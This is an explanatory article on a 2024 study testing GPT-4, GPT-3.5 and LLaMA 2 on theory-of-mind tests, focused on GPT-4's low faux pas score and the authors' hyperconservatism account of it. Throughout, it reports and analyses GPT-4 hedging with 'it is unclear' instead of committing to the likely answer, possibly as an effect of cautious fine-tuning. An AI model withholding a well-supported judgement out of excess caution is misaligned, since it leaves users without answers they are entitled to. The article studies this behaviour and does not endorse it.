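# Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test: the hyperconservatism explanation of Cristina Becchio's team

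## The faux pas test and GPT-4's low score in spring 2023

The faux pas test measures theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe, want or feel. It uses short stories in which someone gives offence without meaning to, with four questions after each. In April 2023 a research team gave this test and four other tests of theory of mind to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 matched or beat people on the other four tests but did much worse than people on the faux pas test. The researchers came to think that GPT-4 could infer what the characters did not know but would not commit to that conclusion, a tendency they named hyperconservatism.

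Cristina Becchio, who leads the team, studied philosophy before turning to neuroscience and now investigates how people's movements reveal their mental states, according to the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf's profile *Cristina Becchio*. James Strachan, a research fellow at the same hospital, was the study's first author. He explained in PsyPost's *Stunning AI discovery* that judging how well AI systems draw conclusions about people's minds takes "a systematic approach with comparison against human samples". So Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the same stories to models and people and marked both by the same rules in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*.

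GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation, so developers train it further. This stage, called fine-tuning, turns the model into a chat assistant and shapes how it answers, including how readily it asserts things it cannot fully support. The team tested the fine-tuned chat versions through the ordinary ChatGPT website, so a low score could come from the underlying model or from the fine-tuning.

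### Jill's curtains

The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the faux pas test in 1999 as a way to recognise Asperger syndrome and high-functioning autism in children aged about 7 to 11. It is harder than most clinical tests of theory of mind, which suit a mental age of four to six.

In one of the stories Jill has just moved house. She buys new curtains with her mother and has only just put them up when her best friend Lisa comes round. Lisa calls the curtains horrible and hopes that Jill is "going to get some new ones". Jill changes the subject. Then come the questions:

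1. Did somebody in the story say something they should not have said? (The right answer is "yes" for every story.)
2. Which remark was it?
3. A check on the facts of the story, different each time.
4. Did Lisa know that the curtains were new? (The correct answer to this question, the belief question, is always no.)

To recognize the faux pas, a reader has to understand that Jill is hurt and that Lisa does not know the curtains are new. The story states neither. A reader infers Lisa's ignorance by assuming that best friends do not normally insult each other's shopping, and perhaps by noticing that it would be odd for Lisa to hope for new curtains if she knew these were new.

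Under the 1999 rules, a story earns its point only if all four answers are right. Strachan and colleagues scored only the belief question, giving 1 for "no" and 0 for anything else. They mainly wanted to know whether the respondent understood the speaker's state of mind, and the first question had turned out to measure something else as well. Several people answered "no" to the first question because they thought it was about blame. They reasoned that the speaker had forgotten and so had done nothing wrong. These people had understood the story but would have scored 0 on it under the 1999 rules.

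Changing the marking scheme of an established test could raise doubts about the results, so the team also marked everything the old way. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* shows that people's scores fell, for the reason just given, while the models' scores hardly changed. People still outscored GPT-4 by about 27 percentage points (P = 0.002) and GPT-3.5 by about 67, so the choice of scoring did not create GPT-4's deficit.

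### What earlier models had done

Language models had done poorly on the test up to then. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) gave the ten original stories, plus ten control stories without a faux pas, to 14 language models, which did not include GPT-4. The best of them, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, got all four questions right in 4 stories out of 10. ChatGPT did so in 3, while children aged 9 to 11 average 8.2. The researchers concluded that such models do not have a strong notion of social intelligence or theory of mind.

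On the belief question alone, Shapira and colleagues found that ChatGPT was right in 7 of 10 stories. It was also right in 9 of the 10 control stories, at least one of which has "yes" as the correct answer, so a habit of answering "no" is unlikely to fully explain these results. The wording of the prompt matters here, because the researchers told the models to answer only "yes" or "no" and, if in doubt, to give the most probable answer.

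They had also let the models answer the first question freely, without that instruction, and rated ChatGPT's answers as equivocal in all 20 stories (one example was "difficult to say for sure"). They treated this as part of the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to credit a machine with understanding because its replies sound intelligent. So they had recorded the hedging, but took it as a sign of weak understanding. Shapira was also first author of *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), which warned against using psychological tests designed for humans to test models at all.

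### The scores

For each test, Becchio's team opened 15 chats with each model. In a faux pas chat, the experimenter presented 15 stories one after another, each with four questions. Ten of the stories were already published. The team wrote the other five on the same pattern but with different content, in case the published ones were in the models' training data. ChatGPT kept no memory between chats, so the team could treat each chat as one participant. Fifty-one native English speakers took the faux pas test online in June and July 2023, typing their answers into free-text boxes.

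GPT-4 scored well below the human sample (P = 0.00005, r = 0.55). GPT-3.5 did worse (P = 0.00000006, r = 0.72), scoring near zero on every story except one. P is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model and the people performed alike. The effect size r runs from 0 to 1 here, and by convention anything above 0.5 is large. The estimate of r for GPT-4 is imprecise because it comes from only 15 chats, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval (0.33 to 0.71) is a substantial gap.

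Beside these figures, the paper prints "Z = −0.40" for GPT-4. This looks like a difference in scores, which would put GPT-4 about 40 percentage points below people and GPT-3.5, at −0.80, about 80 points below. It cannot be the Z statistic of the significance test, because the team calculated r by dividing Z by the square root of the number of observations. With 15 chats and 51 people, an r of 0.55 implies a Z of about 4.5. *Decoding Minds*, the doctoral thesis of co-author Albergo, supports this reading. It reports another version of the analysis and gives GPT-4's figure as −0.50, with an interval from −0.60 to −0.30, which is plausible for a gap in scores but impossible for a highly significant Z.

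GPT-4's scores showed no clear difference between the published stories and the new ones, so unfamiliar text does not explain its low score. On the other tests in the battery, it was nearly perfect, as people were, at predicting where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. It outscored people on irony, hints and the "strange stories", which involve lies, misdirection and misunderstandings. GPT-3.5 matched people on most of these tests but scored lower on irony.

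*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) used a finer scale, with up to six points per story, and reported a score of 92% for GPT-4 on the faux pas test, close to the 95% of neurotypical adults. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German, far above the floor. The scoring, the prompts and the model versions may all have contributed to the difference from the spring 2023 result, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

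### What the wrong answers were

Both GPT models recognised that Jill would feel hurt, and sometimes explained at length why. They lost their points on the question of whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 replied that this was "unclear from the story".

Nearly all the errors were of this non-committal kind. Strachan and colleagues write that only two responses "out of 349" stated that the speaker did know. Their reply to a reviewer, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, ties the 349 to responses "coded as errors", though in the paper the phrase reads as if it meant all the responses. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each answered the belief question for 15 stories in each of 15 chats, which makes 450 answers, so 349 is too small to be the total but fits as the number of errors. On that reading, about 78% of the answers were wrong, and 347 of the 349 wrong answers were non-committal.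 At least 124 of the errors must be GPT-4's, out of its 225 answers, because GPT-3.5 gave only 225 answers in all.

One story was scored differently because its belief question can be read two ways. Alice wins a story competition, and the next day she tells Emma, who had been away and badly wanted to win, that she is sorry about Emma's story. The question is whether Alice realised that Emma had not heard the results. She did not when she spoke, but she probably did by the end of the conversation. Some people and some models answered "yes" in that second sense, and the team accepted it for this story only, so those answers are not among the errors. Leaving the story out did not change the overall pattern.

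The team also tried a more generous marking scheme, which gave credit to any answer that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, even without endorsing it. An answer such as "perhaps Lisa didn't know, perhaps she did" would have counted. GPT-4's score barely rose, because in most of its non-committal answers it wrote only that the story gives no answer, without mentioning that the speaker might not have known.

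### Is "it is unclear" an error?

Taken literally, GPT-4 had a point. Nothing in the story rules out that Lisa knew about the curtains and was being unkind.

Reviewer 1, one of the journal's referees, felt the same way about another story, the team's example in the first version of the paper. Uncle Tom tells his hosts that he likes cakes except for apple pie, but they have made him an apple pie. The expected answer is that he did not know they had made one. Reviewer 1 was less sure, because Tom might have thought that his hosts had known about his dislike and forgotten it. Something similar had happened to someone close to the reviewer, with a banana cake. Reviewer 1 called it "highly questionable" to rely on a test of theory of mind that penalises a non-committal answer.

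The authors replied that 78.40% of people had given the expected answer on the apple pie story, the second-lowest figure for any story. They replaced it in the paper with the curtains story, where the figure was 92.16%. The curtains story was a better illustration, but the apple pie story still counted in the test.

A stronger answer to the objection appears elsewhere in the reply, where Becchio's team told a different reviewer that non-committal answers were "virtually non-existent" among people. On the apple pie story, about 11 of 51 people did not give the expected answer. If hardly anyone was non-committal, most of those 11 must have decided that Tom did know. They were writing in free-text boxes, so they could have answered "can't tell" just as GPT-4 could.

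Whether "it is unclear" counts as an error depends on what the test is for. The answer is correct about what the text strictly proves, but it falls short as a reply to the question people evidently heard, which was something like "what do you make of Lisa?" The team calls the answers incorrect "at least when compared against human responses", and that qualification seems right. The low score is solid evidence that GPT-4 did not respond as people do, but much weaker evidence that it failed to understand the story. A model that could not infer what Lisa knew and a model that inferred she probably didn't know, but without proof, could both have written the same sentence. To tell them apart, the team needed a question that "it is unclear" would not answer, so that same spring they asked GPT-4 whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know.

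## Three explanations and a reworded question, April to May 2023

Becchio's team designed the new question to decide between three explanations of GPT-4's non-committal answers. The explanations differ on what GPT-4 had inferred when it gave those answers.

Under the "failure of inference" hypothesis, GPT-4 did not infer that Lisa did not know. A reader has to supply the rule that it is rude to call a friend's new curtains horrible, and a model that could not supply it would have no basis for judging what Lisa knew. Becchio's team uses "inference" to mean any reasoning from premises to a conclusion, without implying that a model reasons as a brain does. The team added this definition after a reviewer complained about anthropomorphic language, according to the exchange that Nature Human Behaviour published.

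The "Buridan's ass" hypothesis is named after an old puzzle linked to the 14th-century philosopher Jean Buridan. A perfectly rational donkey stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. GPT-4 might similarly come up with two explanations, that Lisa did not know and that she knew and was being blunt, without ranking one above the other. A few of the original answers read like this, mentioning that the speaker might not have known, but only as one possibility among several.

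The third explanation, hyperconservatism, is that GPT-4 comes up with the possibilities and ranks Lisa's ignorance as the most likely, but is too cautious to assert it. Becchio's team suspected that this caution came from the training that makes chat models careful.

### The faux pas likelihood test

For the curtains story, the change in the belief question looks like this:

- Original wording: Did Lisa know that the curtains were new?
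- New wording: Is it more likely that Lisa knew or did not know that the curtains were new?

Strachan and colleagues call this version the faux pas likelihood test, and each hypothesis predicts a different result. If GPT-4 could not make the inference, it should not offer the right answer even as a plausible possibility. If it was stuck like the donkey, it should offer several explanations and treat them as equally good. If it was hyperconservative, it should answer that Lisa probably did not know, since the new question lets it answer without claiming certainty.

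The team kept the rest of the procedure the same. Between April and May 2023, they opened 15 new chats with each GPT model and went through the same 15 stories in each chat. No human participants took this version. The team had not yet recruited the human sample for the original test, so they were looking for the cause of GPT-4's answers before they could compare them with those of their own participants.

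They also gave the models a second chance to answer. If a model chose the wrong option or would not choose, the experimenter asked for the most likely explanation of why the speaker had made the remark. The experimenter asked this only if the model had already agreed that someone in the story had said something they should not have, because otherwise there was nothing to explain. A right answer earned 2 points without this follow-up and 1 point after it, and a wrong answer earned 0. The team then rescaled the points to compare them with the original scores.

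GPT-4 gave the right answer for all 15 stories in all 15 chats and never needed the follow-up. With the original wording, at least 124 of its 225 answers had been wrong.

GPT-3.5 improved even more. It had originally scored near zero on all but one of the stories. Now it needed the follow-up on only about 3% of items and failed to recognise the faux pas on about 9%, so it was right without help nearly nine times out of ten. These must be percentages of its 225 answers (roughly 7 and 20), because 3% of 15 stories is less than one story. Allowing the follow-up makes the comparison with its original score slightly generous, but it affected too few answers to explain the improvement.

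ChatGPT's score of 7 out of 10 on the belief question in the study by Shapira and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because they also asked it for a best guess.

### Why the team settled on hyperconservatism

The right answer appeared every time, so Becchio's team rejected the hypothesis that GPT-4 had failed to infer it. GPT-4 also always ranked that answer first, so they rejected the Buridan's ass hypothesis too. They concluded that the original low score came from "an overly conservative approach that prevented commitment to the most likely explanation".

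The evidence against the Buridan's ass hypothesis is strong. A model with no preference might still pick an option when forced to choose, but it would sometimes pick "knew", and GPT-4 never did. The original answers also count against the hypothesis. When Strachan and colleagues gave credit for merely mentioning the speaker's ignorance, GPT-4's score barely rose, whereas a model with no preference between two explanations would probably mention both.

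The evidence against a failure of inference is weaker. This hypothesis predicted that GPT-4 would be unable to generate the right answer, but the new question supplied that answer as one of two options. GPT-4 was clearly not guessing, since guessing would have earned about half the points, but choosing an explanation is easier than coming up with one.

The 225 answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. ChatGPT's input included the earlier part of each chat, so after a few stories it could have repeated the pattern of its previous answers. The 15 separate chats are a better count. The first answer in each was right, and no earlier answer could have prompted it.

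### Unclear, but probably not

Suppose a neighbour's windows are dark at eight in the evening. If you asked a careful person whether she is at home, they might say they can't tell, but if you asked which is more likely, they would say she is probably out. The two answers are consistent because the questions are different. GPT-4's answers about Lisa were consistent in the same way. In one chat it answered that it was unclear whether she knew, and in another that she probably did not, so the later answer does not show that the earlier one was a mistake.

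GPT-4's caution was excessive only if the evidence was good enough for a plain "no". The faux pas likelihood test cannot establish this, because it shows which explanation the model rates as more likely but not by how much. A model would answer "more likely that she did not know" whether it put the chance of Lisa's ignorance at 95% or 55%. At 55%, "it is unclear" would be a sensible reply to the original question.

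The reason to call GPT-4's caution excessive is that most people evidently thought the evidence about the curtains was sufficient. In a test of social understanding, their judgment is a reasonable standard for when to speak plainly, but it doesn't show how sure GPT-4 was.

### The reasons the models gave

The models often gave reasons for their answers without being asked. While marking the responses, the experimenters noticed that some right answers came with much better reasons than others, so they sorted them into types.

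In what the team called a full explanation, the model goes beyond the story and considers what would have happened otherwise. In the team's example, Alice probably did not realise that Emma had not heard the competition results, because if she had realised this, she would have taken more care not to give them away. In its reply to the reviewers, the team describes this as the kind of reasoning that solves a faux pas, namely that the speaker would not have made the remark if they had known.

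In their example of a circular explanation, Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she made her comment "without realizing that Jill had just purchased them", which only restates that she did not know.

Other answers fell in between. Some relied on a fact in the story, such as Becky coming late to class and missing the news that Simon was ill. Others gave no reason, or repeated details that explained nothing. For both GPT models, circular explanations were the most common kind of elaboration and full ones were rare.

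The supplement therefore contains a more cautious reading than the paper's main text. The authors write in the main text that GPT-4 "successfully generated inferences about the mental states of the speaker", but in the supplement they write that the explanations suggest that "successes did not all follow from correct inference". They do refer to this analysis in the discussion, where they accept that the right answers may not reflect human-like reasoning.

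GPT-4's circular reasons are weak evidence that it had not made the inference. The question asked only which option was more likely, and people also justify obvious judgements badly, if they justify them at all. The team had no human explanations of these answers for comparison, and the reason a model writes after its answer is not a reliable record of how it reached that answer. But a full explanation would at least have stated the right reasoning. Because so few answers contained one, the claim that GPT-4 inferred what Lisa knew depends almost entirely on which option it chose.

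### Withheld, or not made until asked?

Two kinds of reader could give the same answers about the curtains story. A cautious reader sees at once that Lisa can't have known, but does not say so because the story does not prove it. A literal reader looks for a sentence about what Lisa knew, finds none and stops there. Both would write "it is unclear", and both would say that Lisa probably did not know if asked which was more likely. Hyperconservatism, as Becchio's team defines it, describes only the cautious reader.

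The faux pas likelihood test cannot show whether GPT-4 made the inference on its own or whether the request for a comparison prompted it. The experimenter sent each story and its questions together, so GPT-4 received that request before it wrote anything.

GPT-4's original answers were slightly more like a literal reader's than a cautious reader's. A cautious reader could safely have written that Lisa might not have known, and GPT-4 seldom wrote even that. This is only weak evidence, because the team could not have seen an inference that GPT-4 left out of its answer. The GPT-4 of spring 2023 did not write out separate reasoning before it answered, and the team could not examine its internal workings.

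Becchio's team describes both readers. In the results section, they write that GPT-4 identifies the most likely explanation but holds it back. In the discussion, they write that GPT models "do not compute these inferences spontaneously to reduce uncertainty". If GPT-4 did not make the inference until someone asked for it, it had no conclusion to hold back in the original test.

The wording on this point differs in other versions of the work. In the matching sentence of her thesis, which the university's repository dates to 1 March 2024, Albergo writes that the models have the competence for such inferences "but may refrain from using it under uncertain circumstances", which could describe either reader. In *Testing Theory of Mind in GPT Models and Humans*, a conference abstract with the study's earlier title, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues attribute the low score to "conservatism in drawing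 conclusions", while the published abstract refers to caution about "committing to conclusions". Drawing a conclusion means making the inference, whereas committing to one means standing by an inference already made.

Reviewer 2 objected that if GPT-4 were too cautious to go beyond the text, it should also have failed the hints test, where it had outscored people. The authors replied that respondents are invited to speculate in the hints test, but in the faux pas test they must speculate and then commit to a conclusion. This is a fair answer, and it is consistent with the effect of the new wording. But the literal-reader explanation fits equally well, because a question about what someone is hinting at asks for the inference directly, while a literal reader can answer "Did Lisa know?" without making one.

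In the same reply, the authors cited other research in which GPT-4 could also speculate about what characters were thinking but had particular difficulty turning that speculation into a plan of action.

The difference would matter outside the test. If GPT-4 makes the inference but doesn't state it, a user can get it by asking for a best guess, and GPT-4 might still use it when, say, helping Jill write a message to Lisa. If GPT-4 makes the inference only on request, it could miss Lisa's ignorance whenever nobody asks. A better test would give GPT-4 a task that depends on what Lisa knew, such as continuing the conversation, without mentioning her knowledge.

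The faux pas likelihood test supports the more modest claim that GPT-4 could pick out the likelier explanation when asked to compare the two. Even that claim was open to doubt in spring 2023, because "did not know" was the right choice for all 15 stories, so a model that always chose it would also have scored 100%.

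## Reviewers' doubts, LLaMA 2's high score and a second test, October 2023 to February 2024

One of the paper's reviewers had a similar worry about tests with only one right answer. The conference abstract by Strachan and colleagues, which has the study's earlier title, covers only people and the GPT models and mentions no check for a bias toward one answer. On 6 October 2023 the editors of Nature Human Behaviour declined to publish the manuscript but invited a revision. Reviewer 1's report led the team to test another company's model, and Reviewer 2's led them to write a second follow-up test.

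### The model that beat people

Reviewer 1 complained that OpenAI does not release ChatGPT's parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and that it changes the model over time. As a result, nobody could repeat the experiment exactly or know why a repeat had given different results. Reviewer 1 suggested adding an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and keep, and named Meta's LLaMA 2 as an example. The editors told the team to add one.

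Between October and November 2023 the team ran the whole battery of tests on the chat version of LLaMA 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models often failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question, so the paper's main results for LLaMA 2 come from the largest model.

LLaMA 2 was the weakest of the three main models overall. It had no trouble predicting where a character would look for a moved object, but it scored below people on irony, hints and the strange stories. On the faux pas test, where GPT-4 had done badly, it scored higher than people (P = 0.002, r = 0.44). It got a perfect score in 14 of its 15 chats and did about equally well on the published stories and the new ones. Under the 1999 rules, it scored about 13 percentage points higher than people.

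Even the smallest version of LLaMA 2 scored well above GPT-4, though it would be strange to conclude that it understood people better. In the supplement, Strachan and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version scored about 5 points below the largest, and the 7-billion-parameter version about 25 points below, or near 75%. The experimenters often had to regenerate the smallest version's replies to get something they could mark.

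Reviewer 1 had warned that an open-weight model would make the study easier to repeat without making its results much more general. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Michaelov and Rivière, 2026) supports the warning. It tested 41 open-weight models on stories about characters with false beliefs. Only 34% were sensitive to what the stories implied about a character's knowledge, so results from one open-weight model don't reliably apply to others.

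### A test whose right answer never changes

Reviewer 2 asked GPT-4 fifteen times, without giving it a story, whether someone in the story had said something they should not have, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes". It also nearly always answered "yes" when asked, again without a story, whether it was more likely that Joe knew Mike was in the cubicles. A model with this tendency could pass a test whose right answer is always "yes" even if it ignored the stories.

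The authors answered the details well. They had scored only the belief question, where a habit of answering "yes" would have lowered the score, and only two of the GPT models' errors were of that kind. A misprint in one of the manuscript's figures had also misled the reviewer. It cut the likelihood question short, so the team seemed to have asked only whether it was more likely that the speaker knew. They had actually asked whether it was more likely that the speaker "knew or did not know", which "yes" does not answer.

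But the authors accepted the point behind the objection, that a model might have a response bias towards "didn't know" regardless of the story. Such a bias could explain the GPT models' good results on the faux pas likelihood test, and LLaMA 2's high scores on both that test and the original.

A paper by Shapira and colleagues, which Reviewer 2 had told the authors to read, already contained an example of response bias. When asked whether anyone had said something they should not have, one version of Flan-T5 was right on nine of the ten faux pas stories and on none of the ten control stories. If it had been tested only on the faux pas stories, it would have seemed very good at recognising faux pas.

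The original test, *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* by Baron-Cohen, O'Riordan and colleagues (1999), included control stories, but Becchio's team had left them out. The controls would have exposed a bias on the first question. They are a less reliable check on the belief question, because the version of the test described in the review *What Do You Have in Mind?* omits that question from the control stories. The team wrote new stories instead.

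### Three remarks to Michael

At school Michael was awkward, had trouble making friends and spent his time alone writing poetry. He has since become much more confident. At his ten-year reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class, and over drinks she makes one of three remarks:

- In the faux pas version, she describes a very awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there tonight.
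- In the neutral version, she asks whether Michael knows where the bar is.
- In the knowledge-implied version, she asks whether he still writes poetry.

In the last question, respondents judge whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was her old classmate. The rest of the story stays the same, so a respondent who follows it should change their answer when the remark changes.

The team wrote six stories like this and called the result the belief likelihood test. In another, Jeremy parks his new, bright green sports car outside the office. Depending on the version, his colleague Sophie calls it the ugliest car she has ever seen, mentions her broken alarm clock or says she would love to go for a ride after work.

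This time the team put every item in a separate chat, as Reviewer 1 had suggested, so no model could copy its previous answer. Each model answered each of the 18 items (six stories with three remarks each) in 15 chats, giving 270 answers, 90 for each kind of remark. The team also recruited 900 people, about 50 per item, who each read one version of one story. The team scored "didn't know" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "knew" as +1, then averaged the scores for each version of each story.

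An invented example shows why this works better than the earlier tests. Vera ignores the stories and always answers that the speaker didn't know, while Paul reads them and bases his answers on them.

| Test (invented results) | Vera | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Original faux pas test | 15 out of 15 | 15 out of 15 |
| Faux pas likelihood test | 15 out of 15 | 15 out of 15 |
| Belief likelihood test, faux pas remarks | −1 | −1 |
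| Belief likelihood test, neutral remarks | −1 | 0 |
| Belief likelihood test, knowledge-implied remarks | −1 | +1 |

### Who followed the story

Strachan and colleagues compared the answers with chi-square tests, which check whether the mix of "knew", "didn't know" and "unsure" differs between two kinds of remark by more than chance would explain. A larger χ² means stronger evidence of a difference, but χ² also grows with the number of answers, and people gave over three times as many as each model. Dividing χ² by the number of answers compared and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, which measures the size of the difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

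| | Faux pas against neutral | V | Knowledge implied against neutral | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | χ²(2) = 56.20, P = 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.30 | χ²(2) = 143, P = 7 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | χ²(2) = 109, P = 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.78 | χ²(2) = 18.10, P = 0.0004 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | χ²(1) = 8.44, P = 0.007 | 0.22 | χ²(1) = 21.50, P = 0.00002 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 2 | χ²(1) = 20.20, P = 0.00003 | 0.33 | χ²(1) = 1.80, P = 0.18 | 0.10 |

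As expected, people and both GPT models shifted towards "didn't know" after a faux pas and towards "knew" when the remark implied knowledge. This is the best evidence in the study that GPT-4's perfect score on the faux pas likelihood test did not come from a habit of answering "didn't know". LLaMA 2 shifted only after a faux pas. When the remark implied knowledge, as when Amanda asked about the poetry or Sophie about a ride, its answers did not clearly differ from its answers to the neutral remarks.

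GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 always picked a side, but GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of 90 answers about neutral remarks, compared with 28 of 303 for people. After a faux pas, GPT-4 was unsure in 6 of 90 answers and people in 11 of 303. GPT-4's uncertainty about the neutral remarks seems reasonable. A question about where the bar is doesn't show whether Amanda has recognised Michael, and if anything, people were overconfident.

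The results for the knowledge-implied remarks fit the team's explanation less well. GPT-4 was unsure in 17 of 90 answers, while people were unsure in none of 298. In the spring, GPT-4 had always given an answer when asked which explanation was more likely. This time it often didn't, even though people found the hint clear. Perhaps GPT-4's caution sometimes extends to saying what is likely, or perhaps it was really less sure than people were. Each story had 15 chats, so most of the 17 unsure answers could also have come from one story.

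### Offence at a question about the bar

The experimenters also asked whether anyone had said something they should not have. After a faux pas, all three models answered "yes" every time, and people did so 84% of the time. With the other remarks, which the team had not written as faux pas, the rates of "yes" were very different:

| | Neutral remark | Knowledge-implied remark |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 30% |
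| GPT-4 | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA 2 | 100% | 100% |

Some of the knowledge-implied remarks could hurt. Michael might not enjoy a reminder of his lonely years, so the 30% of people who objected were not necessarily wrong. It is much harder to object to a question about where the bar is, yet LLaMA 2 flagged it as wrong in every chat.

The questions may have encouraged this. The respondent next had to report what the person should not have said, which implies that the person had said something wrong. Shapira and colleagues found that every model they tested except ChatGPT failed this question on all ten control stories. A model that sees both questions at once could take the second as a clue to the first. People saw the same questions and mostly weren't misled, so LLaMA 2's result is still a failure, but the questions may have contributed to it as much as the stories did.

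### How strong is the case against LLaMA 2?

LLaMA 2 did not always attribute ignorance. It answered "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, and the difference was about as large as it was for people. To produce a χ² of 20.20 from 90 answers after each type of remark, it must have answered "knew" at least 18 times after neutral remarks.

The case against it therefore depends on the comparison between the neutral and knowledge-implied remarks, where the team found no significant difference. That could mean there was no difference or that the test was too weak to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, the team calculated a Bayes factor of 0.56, which means the results were about 1.8 times as likely if LLaMA 2 treated the two kinds of remark alike as if it didn't. By convention, a ratio below 3 to 1 is weak evidence.

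The statistics also treat the 90 answers as independent. They aren't, because there are 15 answers to each of six stories, and a model that misreads a story once will probably misread it again. Opening a new chat prevents the model from copying its earlier answer, but the answers still come from only six stories. The same problem affects GPT-4, whose shift towards "knew" depends on the same six hints.

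Even if LLaMA 2 did miss the hints, the reason may have been something other than a bias towards ignorance. It may have been bad at hints, since it was the only model that scored below people on the hinting test. Sophie never mentions that the car is Jeremy's, so a reader has to work out that she probably wouldn't talk about going for a ride unless she knew. Or LLaMA 2 may have first treated the speaker's remark as wrong, as it always did, and then given ignorance as the natural excuse.

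In the published abstract, the authors call LLaMA 2's superiority "illusory" and "possibly" due to a bias towards attributing ignorance, but in the discussion they write only that its perfect performance "may be illusory". The weaker wording fits the evidence better. LLaMA 2's answers on the new test and its tendency to find offence everywhere are good reasons not to trust its score on the original test, but they don't establish how it got that score.

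### Familiar tests and a temporary snapshot

Reviewer 2 agreed that the revised paper was stronger but still opposed publication, mainly objecting that many of the tests were too familiar. If 241 × 3728 = 898,448 appeared ten thousand times in a machine's training data, the reviewer argued, its right answer doesn't show that it can multiply. To show that, it has to solve a problem that wasn't in the data. Similarly, a child who passes a classic false-belief test has probably worked out the answer, but the test may have appeared many times in a language model's training data.

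The reviewer had asked for versions that change the familiar pattern, and the team had given the models and 757 people four variations from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. One of them put the hidden object in a transparent container. Both GPT models failed three of the four variations. People failed two, including the one with the transparent container, so the team argued that the models' failures were hard to interpret. Reviewer 2 objected that people get multiplication questions wrong too, but what matters is whether they go wrong in the same way as the machine. The reviewer felt that the team had glossed over this.

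This objection casts more doubt on GPT-4's successes than on the explanation of its failure. Familiarity cannot easily explain why GPT-4 did badly on a published test, or why its answers changed depending on the remark in six stories that the team had just written.

Reviewer 2 also called the study a "temporary snapshot" of a field where new models and harder tests kept appearing. The dates of the experiments partly support this criticism. The team tested GPT-4 on the original faux pas questions in April 2023 and on the belief likelihood test in October and November. OpenAI was changing ChatGPT in the meantime, so the two results may come from slightly different versions of the model.

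The authors replied that they had used several tests rather than relying on one famous one. These included an irony test that was not available online, and they had also added new stories and variants. They thought the pace of change made systematic testing against human samples all the more necessary. Reviewer 1 was satisfied, and on 16 February 2024 the editors asked for the final version.

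## Publication in 2024 and later evidence on caution and fine-tuning

In a paper published on 20 May 2024, Strachan and colleagues proposed that GPT-4's caution results from OpenAI training its models to make up fewer facts and trying to keep users from relying on them too heavily. The story doesn't prove the right answer about Lisa and the curtains, so a model trained this way might decline to give it.

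Becchio's team offered this only as a possibility. They did not compare GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning, and their supporting evidence was other researchers' finding that GPT models had become less likely over time to answer opinion questions. This suggests that how readily a model answers can change between versions, but a model that declines to give opinions may still judge what a character knew.

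They also described the measures as part of the models' "underlying architecture", which is misleading because architecture usually means the design of the network, and the measures they list include training. The difference matters because a developer could train one model to be cautious and another with the same architecture to be bold.

### The reviewers on caution

Reviewer 3 had been much surer of the cause. In the exchange that Nature Human Behaviour published, the reviewer wrote that "the only issue with faux pas is the safety fine-tuning" and blamed the ChatGPT interface more than GPT-4 itself. The reviewer also wanted the abstract to say that the experiments conclusively showed human-level theory of mind.

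The authors agreed that GPT-4's low score came from excessive caution, but they did not say in their reply that safety fine-tuning had caused this caution. The published abstract is also worded more carefully than Reviewer 3 wanted, describing the models' behaviour as "consistent with" the outputs of human reasoning about minds.

Reviewer 2 objected that such a cautious model should have failed the hinting test too, which is a harder problem for the training explanation. The authors had replied that the hinting test only calls for speculation, while the belief question also requires the model to commit to an answer.

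Another experiment weakens that reply. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux gave ChatGPT the hinting test. GPT-3.5 usually offered several hypotheses, often including the right one, and sometimes added that it was unsure. It scored 40–45%, but 60–80% when given extra cues or more pointed questions about the characters' intentions. GPT-4 scored about 67%, compared with around 80% for people.

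So hedging can lower scores on the hinting test, as Reviewer 2 expected, and a more direct question can reduce hedging there too. That fits a general tendency toward caution in these models, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored close to 100% on hints when Becchio's team tested it. Differences in prompts or marking may be part of the reason.

### Competence and performance

Strachan and colleagues distinguish between GPT models' competence, or what they can do, and their performance, or what they actually do on a test. They suggest that the models may be able to make humanlike inferences about minds, but respond differently from people when the evidence is incomplete. Similarly, a student who can do long division might leave a question blank because wrong answers lose marks.

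Becchio's team thinks people settle on a likely explanation because they need to act. Jill has to decide whether to forgive Lisa, laugh or change the subject, and she can't wait for proof of what Lisa knew. People generally dislike social uncertainty and will go to some trouble to reduce it. GPT-4 didn't have to decide how to respond to Lisa, so it could leave the question open without consequence. The team connects this need to act with having a body, since brains evolved to make choices such as whether to approach or avoid someone.

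This plausibly explains why people commit to an answer, but not why GPT-4 didn't. LLaMA 2 has no body either, yet it never answered "unsure" in the belief likelihood test. GPT-4's hedging must come from something the two models do not share, possibly their training.

In June 2024, Strachan told PsyPost that GPT-4's "conservatism in identifying faux pas" was one way its responses differed from people's. He still thought the models' sensitivity to mental states in stories resembled that of high-performing humans. But he warned that the tests assume the subject has a mind, which is fair for people but not for language models. He also cautioned that the study "only measured the performance of humans and LLMs".

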